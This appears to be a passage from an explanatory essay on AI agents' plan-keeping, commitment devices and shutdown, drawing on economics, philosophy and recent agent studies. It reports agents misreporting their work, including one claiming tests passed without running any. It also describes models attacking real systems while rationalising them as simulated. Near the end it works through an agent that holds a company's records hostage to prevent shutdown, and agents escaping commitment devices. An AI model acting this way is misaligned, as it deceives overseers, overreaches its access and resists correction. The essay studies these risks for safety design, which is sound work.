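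Agents also depart from their plans in real use. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps on average. The comparison used only six broad types of action, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another counted as keeping its plan. Sessions with larger departures were no more likely to end with the developer changing the agent's code. This suggests that most departures didn't harm the code, but it doesn't show whether any abandoned steps mattered for safety.

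The reports that agents wrote afterwards are more worrying, because the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although its log showed that it never ran any. To find out whether an agent carried out a particular safety check, an overseer has to look at the log.

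### Announcements before a choice

Other experiments put language models in games where each player announces a move, sees what the others announced, and then chooses. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six such games. The models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of cases, and when they did, most models usually didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so a departure doesn't show that the model changed its mind.

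To separate the two, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had each agent write a private plan before making its announcement. Groups of five agents played for ten rounds. When all five ran the same model, the rate of broken announcements varied widely by game, from 0% to 62% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 10% to 99% for Llama 4 Maverick.

In the games where agents broke their announcements most often, they had already planned the different move privately in more than 90% of cases. These agents announced one move while planning another and then followed the plan, so they weren't re-planning. An overseer could have predicted their moves well from the private plans, but not from the announcements.

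GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless at least one player accepts a cost. When it broke an announcement, its action matched its private plan only 4.5% of the time, so nearly all the changes came after it had planned. A player who sees that someone else has volunteered can avoid the cost by not volunteering, so it has a reason to reconsider. The rate of broken announcements also rose, from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. A plan is therefore least informative about what an agent will do when the agent is about to learn something relevant to that plan.

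### Goals over a long task

An agent may also abandon a course of action when its payoffs haven't changed. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) gave eight mostly small or older models up to 20 chances to take a reward of 1 and stop, or a reward of 2 if they waited every time. The agents took the smaller reward in about one in six of 84,540 runs. An agent that took it late gained nothing by waiting, since it could have had the same reward at the first step.

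Agents could see what others were doing in half of the conditions. This had almost no effect on how often they gave in, although 5% of those that gave in cited the others' behaviour as their reason. Their explanations also shifted from craving in the early steps to weighing benefits against drawbacks in the later ones. A stated reason is therefore weak evidence of why an agent changed its behaviour.

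*Goal drift* is a departure from the objective in an agent's original instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied it with a simulated fund manager. The agent's instructions set a goal, such as maximising profit, and it then faced pressure to cut emissions instead, through news and messages from its colleagues. All four models tested drifted to some extent.

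In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models released up to late 2025. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal almost perfectly. But when newer models took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift, although the instructions still stated the original goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to that goal.

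Menon and colleagues also changed the agents' goal. They had the agents maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to call for lower emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, but the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

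This resembles the correction in rocks and diamonds, where a resolute agent would have kept collecting rocks, but the models that failed here may have just overlooked the new instruction. Menon and colleagues worry that agents that resist drift may also resist correction. In these tests, however, GPT-5.1 was among the best at both resisting drift and accepting correction.

### Holding to a plan whose premise is false

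In the shutdown study, new information led models to work around a restriction. Agents can also fail in the opposite way, by carrying on when new information should have stopped them. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic investigated four such cases, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

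In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had inferred too much from what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness in pursuing the task.

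Claude Mythos 5 was the most serious case. It could recognise evidence that it was dealing with real systems, but rarely did so during its task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run on its own, the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified about 1% as real, treated 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest.

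Anthropic also went back to many points in the run and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on a harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in as many as 88% of its answers. By the time it carried out the plan, that figure was close to zero. When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. The model's stated beliefs shifted to fit its plan, which is the reverse of how an agent should re-plan.

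Re-planning therefore doesn't correct a false premise if the agent misreads the evidence against it. Binding the agent to its first plan wouldn't have helped either, because that plan was made for a simulation. A complete policy, in the theorems' sense, also specifies what to do if the agent discovers that the target is real, so a resolute agent with a good complete policy would have stopped. The models had no such policy, and their instructions didn't even specify which systems they were allowed to access.

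More accurate beliefs did not always change what an agent did. At one decision point, Anthropic added evidence that the systems were real. The share of reruns in which Mythos 5 wrote that they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without that evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* likewise concludes that some failures come from how an agent turns information into action, not from missing information. Only telling Mythos 5 outright that the system was on the public internet always kept it from its original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

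The position of an instruction mattered too. Anthropic inserted a reminder to deal only with systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. An instruction given hundreds of steps earlier may therefore have little effect, even if the same words work well in a short test like the one with the maths problems.

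Anthropic later built a simulated copy of the scenario, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the result implies for real systems, and says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

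Another model, an internal research model, did stop by itself when it recognised the name of a real company. That may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Its behaviour changed much more when Anthropic revised the instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. In every rerun with those instructions, it gave up within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline, before it had attacked anyone else.

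## Commitment devices

A *commitment device* limits an agent's freedom to choose later, so that the agent carries out its earlier plan. It can remove an option, penalize it, or give the decision to somebody else. Clearer instructions can also change what the agent will choose later, but they leave it free to choose. Commitment devices matter most when other people act on a forecast of the agent's choice, as when an overseer deploys an agent only if she expects it to comply.

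### Why a well-meaning government needs a rule

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, found this problem in economic policy. Contrary to what they had set out to show, they concluded that governments cannot plan an economy by making the best decision at each point, given the current situation. This holds even if everyone agrees on a fixed objective and the government knows exactly what its policies will do, because people's decisions today depend on what they expect the government to do later.

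Suppose a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there, building dams is better than letting the houses flood. People know this, so they build the houses, and the government pays for the dams. If everyone were sure the government would never build dams, nobody would live there and no houses would flood. Patents raise the same difficulty. Once an invention exists, it is best to let everybody use it, but inventors who expect that have less reason to invent.

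Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker considers the whole future in each decision. But by the time a later decision comes, people have already acted on their expectations of it, and nothing makes the policymaker take into account how those expectations affected what people did.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, give a simple version for inflation. Let p be the inflation rate and q the rate that people expected. In suitable units, the loss to society is

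p²/2 − b(p − q)

The first term is the harm from inflation. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which can reduce unemployment, and b measures how large that benefit is. Suppose b is 2.

A central bank that chooses inflation p after people have formed their expectations q treats q as fixed. Its best choice is p = b = 2, whatever q is. People foresee this, so q is also 2 and the loss is b²/2 = 2. If a rule binds the bank, people expect what the rule prescribes, so p equals q and the second term of the loss is zero. The best rule is then zero inflation, with a loss of 0. But if people trust the rule and the bank then re-optimizes, it sets p = 2 while q is 0, and the loss is 2 − 4 = −2.

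These three outcomes match those of the sophisticated, resolute and naive agents, respectively, in the deployment example. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as the kind of rule that gives no guarantees about later behaviour.

Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In the 1983 model, if the bank breaks its promise, people expect high inflation for one period and then trust it again. A bank that breaks a zero-inflation rule gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, so it will break the rule if it discounts the future at all. The bank can keep a rule that allows some inflation. If it multiplies next period's losses by δ, the lowest inflation rate it will stick to is b(1 − δ)/(1 + δ). With b = 2, this is about 0.11 for δ = 0.9 and 0.67 for δ = 0.5.

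But reputation requires a next period, and none follows a final shutdown. David Gauthier, who defends resolute choice, gives a similar case in *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994). Two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The first farmer's crops ripen earlier, and he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida. Once he has received help, he has nothing to gain by returning it. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. An agent facing permanent shutdown is in the same position as the retiring farmer, unless it cares how people will treat other copies of it.

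### The toxin puzzle

The farmer would like to promise sincerely that he will help, but he can't if he believes he will have good reason not to help. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the same difficulty with only one person. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and the money arrives in the morning, before you would have to drink. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink.

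If you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Ordinary commitment devices would solve this, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or signing a contract that would then give everything you own to your least favourite political party. The billionaire's terms forbid these, along with hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts. Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like. Intentions depend on reasons for acting, and by tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink.

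Gauthier thinks a rational person can form the intention to drink the toxin and will then drink it. In his view, it is rational to make and keep a commitment if you expect doing so to leave you better off than making none, and a million dollars with a day's illness is better than neither. He also compares making up your mind with physical restraint. Suppose you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as an intention, the million would be worth the miserable night. Deciding to drink, and then drinking, gets you the same money without that night.

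Gauthier's opponents can agree that it would be best to make up your mind to drink, if you could, and still deny that drinking is rational when the time comes. *On the Rationalist* objects that Gauthier's argument doesn't rule out cases in which it is rational to make yourself irrational.

Michael Bratman thinks you should not drink, because someone who has the money and leaves the toxin alone will have nothing to regret later. He uses the same test of later regret for temptation. Hinchman (2017) finds this appeal to regret a particularly compelling solution to the puzzle in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*. However, Alberts points out in *Bratman on Intending* that if you know in advance that you won't drink, you can't intend to, so you don't get the million.

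One reason to resist full resoluteness, given in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, is that it makes a person "more like a machine that is locked into the plan". This is a serious objection for people, but someone designing a machine may want it to be locked into its plan.

### A promise to accept shutdown

Suppose the agent in the deployment example has promised to comply with shutdown requests, and the overseer deployed it because she correctly judged the promise to be sincere. When a request comes, the agent can get 4 by complying or 9 by ignoring it. On Gauthier's view, it should keep the promise, because 4 is better than the 0 it would have had without promising. On Bratman's view, it should break the promise and take the 9. An agent that knows it reasons as Bratman recommends can't sincerely promise to comply. For such an agent, the overseer would need one of the devices that Kavka's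 billionaire forbids.

Gauthier's answer also has a limit that matters for shutdown. Suppose complying is worth −3 instead of 4, perhaps because people will undo the agent's work after stopping it. The promise still looks good before deployment, with an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−3) = 7.4. But if a shutdown request comes, keeping the promise leaves the agent worse off than if it had never been deployed.

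According to MacIntosh (2022), one of Gauthier's principles is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. This principle releases the agent from its promise if it is applied to the shutdown request on its own, though Gauthier thinks that adopting general policies can deal with some commitments that turn out badly. A fully resolute agent would still comply, because its plan was best at the start. A designer who relies on Gauthier's kind of reasoning must therefore also ensure that shutdown is no worse for the agent than never running.

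### Comparing the devices

The main kinds of device differ in what they take away and in how an agent might escape them.

| Device | What it removes | Who holds it | How the agent could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting options | The later action | Whoever controls the agent's tools and permissions | Regain access |
| Penalty | The gain from deviating | Whoever detects deviations and imposes the penalty | Avoid detection, or accept the penalty |
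| Delegation | Control over the choice | A third party | Influence or replace the third party |
| Fixed policy with no planner | The search for a better plan | Whoever can change the software | Rewrite the software or use another planner |
| Resolute disposition | The tendency to act on new preferences | The agent itself | Retrain itself, if its plan allows that |

Deleting an option, as Ulysses did, works even if nobody knows how much the agent would gain by taking it, but it covers only the actions somebody thought to delete. For example, an agent that can't disable its off switch may still avoid the places where people use the switch.

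To set a penalty, the overseer has to estimate how much the agent would gain by defying her. In the original deployment example, ignoring the request gains the agent 5, so a penalty above 5 is enough if she always detects defiance. If she detects it only half the time, the penalty has to be above 10. It also has to rise if the agent learns something that makes continuing more valuable.

Delay can help too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pension scheme that protects savers from brief temptations by requiring a month's notice before they can leave. If an agent's revised plans took effect after an hour, and shutdown took a minute, the agent couldn't resist a shutdown request by changing its plan once the request arrived, but it could still plan its resistance beforehand.

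Delegation gives the decision to someone who is still free to re-optimize but has different preferences. In the inflation model, suppose the government hands the decision to a banker for whom b is 0.5 instead of 2. The banker sets inflation at 0.5, people expect this, and society's loss falls from 2 to 0.125. This works only if the government can't dismiss the banker when it wants surprise inflation. An agent could likewise leave the shutdown decision to a separate controller that places no value on the agent's task, provided the agent can't manipulate or replace that controller.

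Running a fixed policy with no run-time planner is the most direct way to make a policy-level proof apply, because the agent executes the policy the designer certified. The designer then has to settle everything in advance. Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) explains why people instead make partial plans and fill in the details later, partly because they have limited time and attention for reasoning. A trained network can respond to situations its designer never considered, but nobody has checked all its responses. It may also have learned to search internally, as the Sokoban agent did, so removing the explicit planner doesn't guarantee that the agent won't plan.

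Gauthier sees an advantage in a resolute disposition because it needs no external commitment device. But other people have to be able to recognise the disposition. The billionaire in Kavka's toxin puzzle has a perfect brain scanner, whereas an overseer has only test results and what the agent writes about its plans.

Economists have studied the value of being able to check a policy. *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* (Stokey, 2003) discusses Atkeson and Kehoe's work on a central bank that can either fix its exchange rate, which the public can see, or target money supply growth, which the public can't see directly. If the bank can bind itself, it chooses whichever method controls inflation more precisely. If it has to rely on its reputation, it chooses the exchange rate, even if that controls inflation somewhat less precisely. By the same reasoning, an overseer may be better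 off with a crude power switch she can inspect than with a sophisticated disposition she can't.

### When the first plan was wrong

A device that holds an agent to a good plan will also hold it to a bad one. The inflation model shows how to weigh this risk. Suppose the rule prescribes zero inflation, but the best rate is really m. The loss is then

(p − m)²/2 − b(p − q)

The rule keeps p and q at zero, so an error of m produces a loss of m²/2. A bank that knows m and can choose freely sets p = m + b. People expect this, and the loss is b²/2, as before. The mistaken rule is better than discretion as long as m is smaller than b, which measures how tempting surprise inflation is. The table also includes the banker with b = 0.5.

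| Error in the rule | Binding rule | Free choice | Delegated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.125 |

Delegation looks best for any error above 0.5, but only because the banker is assumed to know m and to share society's judgment on everything except surprise inflation.

The same trade-off arises if a designer binds an agent to obey every message on its shutdown channel. Reliable obedience may be worth an occasional false alarm. But if an attacker can send the messages, or if stopping halfway leaves heavy machinery in a dangerous position, the rule may do more harm than the disobedience it prevents. A more detailed rule can cover the exceptions that the designer foresees. A safety limit calculated in advance has the same weakness, since an agent that carries forward a residual cap based on a wrong model will reliably follow an incorrect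 cap.

Brendon and Ellison (2017), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, describe how hard it is to revise a binding economic plan. Every model of the economy will eventually need improvement, in ways that nobody can easily foresee. If the government then re-optimizes completely, it arguably breaks its promise, but keeping the old plan is surely not optimal, and Brendon and Ellison see no easy position in between.

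A plan can become undesirable even when the model was right. Brendon and Ellison cite social insurance problems in which the plan that is best at the start eventually drives almost everyone's consumption towards zero, although the policymaker is a utilitarian. They quote the economist Lars Svensson, who asked, "What is special about date zero?"

One proposal is to choose a plan that remains acceptable at every date instead of the plan that is best at the start. Among other things, this rules out a policy if a feasible alternative is better now and at every later date. Under the recommended policies, old promises gradually lose their influence, at about the rate at which the policymaker discounts the future. This may suit taxation, but it would be a bad fit for a promise to accept shutdown, because people may need that promise most when the agent has been running for a long time.

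The case for binding is stronger if later decision-makers may be worse than the first one. Stokey notes that rules that are hard to change protect against misguided, greedy or short-sighted officials. If such officials are likely enough, a simple rule can be worthwhile because it restricts them a lot and a good official only slightly. An agent that misreads evidence under pressure to finish its task resembles the misguided official, so a simple rule about shutdown may be better than its judgement at the time. But if the agent started with the wrong objective, as in rocks and diamonds, the first plan needs correcting.

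A person who relies on someone else's commitment may not want it to last. *A Dynamic Principal Agent Problem with One-sided Commitment* (Zhang and Zhu, 2022) studies an employer whose workers can quit at some expense to themselves. The employer may prefer a worwho isn't bound to stay, because she can later replace him with a cheaper one. An overseer who expects to have better instructions next month has a similar reason not to bind her agent to this month's plan.

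### Devices in the agent's hands

A commitment device helps whoever uses it get their way, and the agent can use one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story about a robber who orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot the man's children. The robber will probably kill the whole family even if he gets the gold. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer affect what he does. The robber's best option is then to leave before the police arrive.

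An agent could use a commitment device against its overseer. Suppose she would gain 3 by shutting it down halfway through a task. Beforehand, the agent arranges for a company's records to become permanently unreadable unless it renews a key every hour. She would lose 5 if that happened, so shutting the agent down would leave her 2 worse off, and she lets it run. The agent never has to carry out the threat, and it benefits from being unable to cancel the arrangement.

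A sophisticated agent has a reason to look for commitment devices because it predicts what could stop its plan, whether its own later choice or the overseer's decision. The agent that avoided the user to preserve its reward function was acting on such a prediction. Even a naive agent may do this if it foresees the overseer's choices but not its own.

In this example, the agent exploits the overseer's re-planning. Before the task, she wants to be known for always shutting down an agent she doubts. Once the records are at risk, she does better by leaving the agent running, just as building dams is better once people have moved onto the flood plain. If a rule bound her to shut the agent down anyway, and the agent knew this, it would gain nothing by putting the records at risk. But if she were wrong about what the agent knew, following the rule would destroy the records.

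Preventing the arrangement is safer than relying on ignoring it later. Designers can restrict an agent's power to take actions whose effects outlast its control, such as scheduling automatic processes, signing contracts or creating other agents. These restrictions also make it harder for the agent to bind itself in useful ways, so the overseer has to decide which commitments to allow.

### Updateless decision theory

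An agent can also be resolute without having made any earlier plan. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent works out which complete policy would have been best according to its initial beliefs, then takes the action that policy assigns to its current observations. The agent uses its observations to identify its situation, but not to change the probabilities by which it compares policies.

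In a standard example called *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, she asks the agent for $100. After heads, she pays the agent $10,000 if she predicts that it would have paid after tails. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays after tails, while an agent that updates its beliefs on the result refuses because paying would now only lose it $100.

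This goes further than Gauthier's principle, because paying after tails leaves the agent worse off than if it had never been willing to pay. The same kind of resoluteness would make an agent accept a shutdown worth −3. When the conditions of the baseline proof hold, updating does not change the value the agent can get.

In the deployment example, an updateless agent can compare policies as if the overseer had not yet decided. It can therefore comply even if it never thought about shutdown before, unlike a resolute agent that makes its first plan after deployment. Whether it complies depends on which beliefs count as its initial ones.

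Suppose those beliefs assign probability x to the overseer having already deployed the agent, whatever its policy, and probability 1 − x to her accurately predicting its behaviour before deciding whether to deploy it. With the original payoffs, complying is worth 8.8 either way, while ignoring requests is worth 9.8x, so the agent complies only if x is below about 0.90. If its designers trained it on text describing it as already deployed, and it treats the resulting beliefs as its starting point, x may be close to 1, in which case it will ignore the request.

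The main open difficulty with the theory is that it doesn't specify when the commitment begins or with what beliefs. This is a version of Svensson's question about date zero. Starting very early gives the agent the most benefit from being predictable, but it then compares policies using beliefs formed when it knew almost nothing. If those beliefs give the wrong odds for the coin, it may keep paying predictors who would never have rewarded it. Starting later gives it better beliefs, but by then it may already have learned the fact that makes keeping the commitment look pointless.

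Limited computing power makes the choice harder, because an agent also learns by calculating. Suppose the predictor uses the millionth digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that works out the digit first may find that paying will certainly lose it $100. To get the benefit of the policy, it has to choose as if it didn't know a mathematical fact that it could easily check. But it still needs to do some mathematics to compare policies, and the theory has no rule for when to stop calculating.

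Agents may also race to commit. If two agents each want the other to give way, each gains by committing before it learns what the other has done, so both may commit to incompatible demands. The same can happen between an agent and its overseer. If the agent's initial beliefs imply that overseers back down when an agent is certain to resist, its best policy may be to resist, and it will follow that policy even after it learns that this overseer won't back down.
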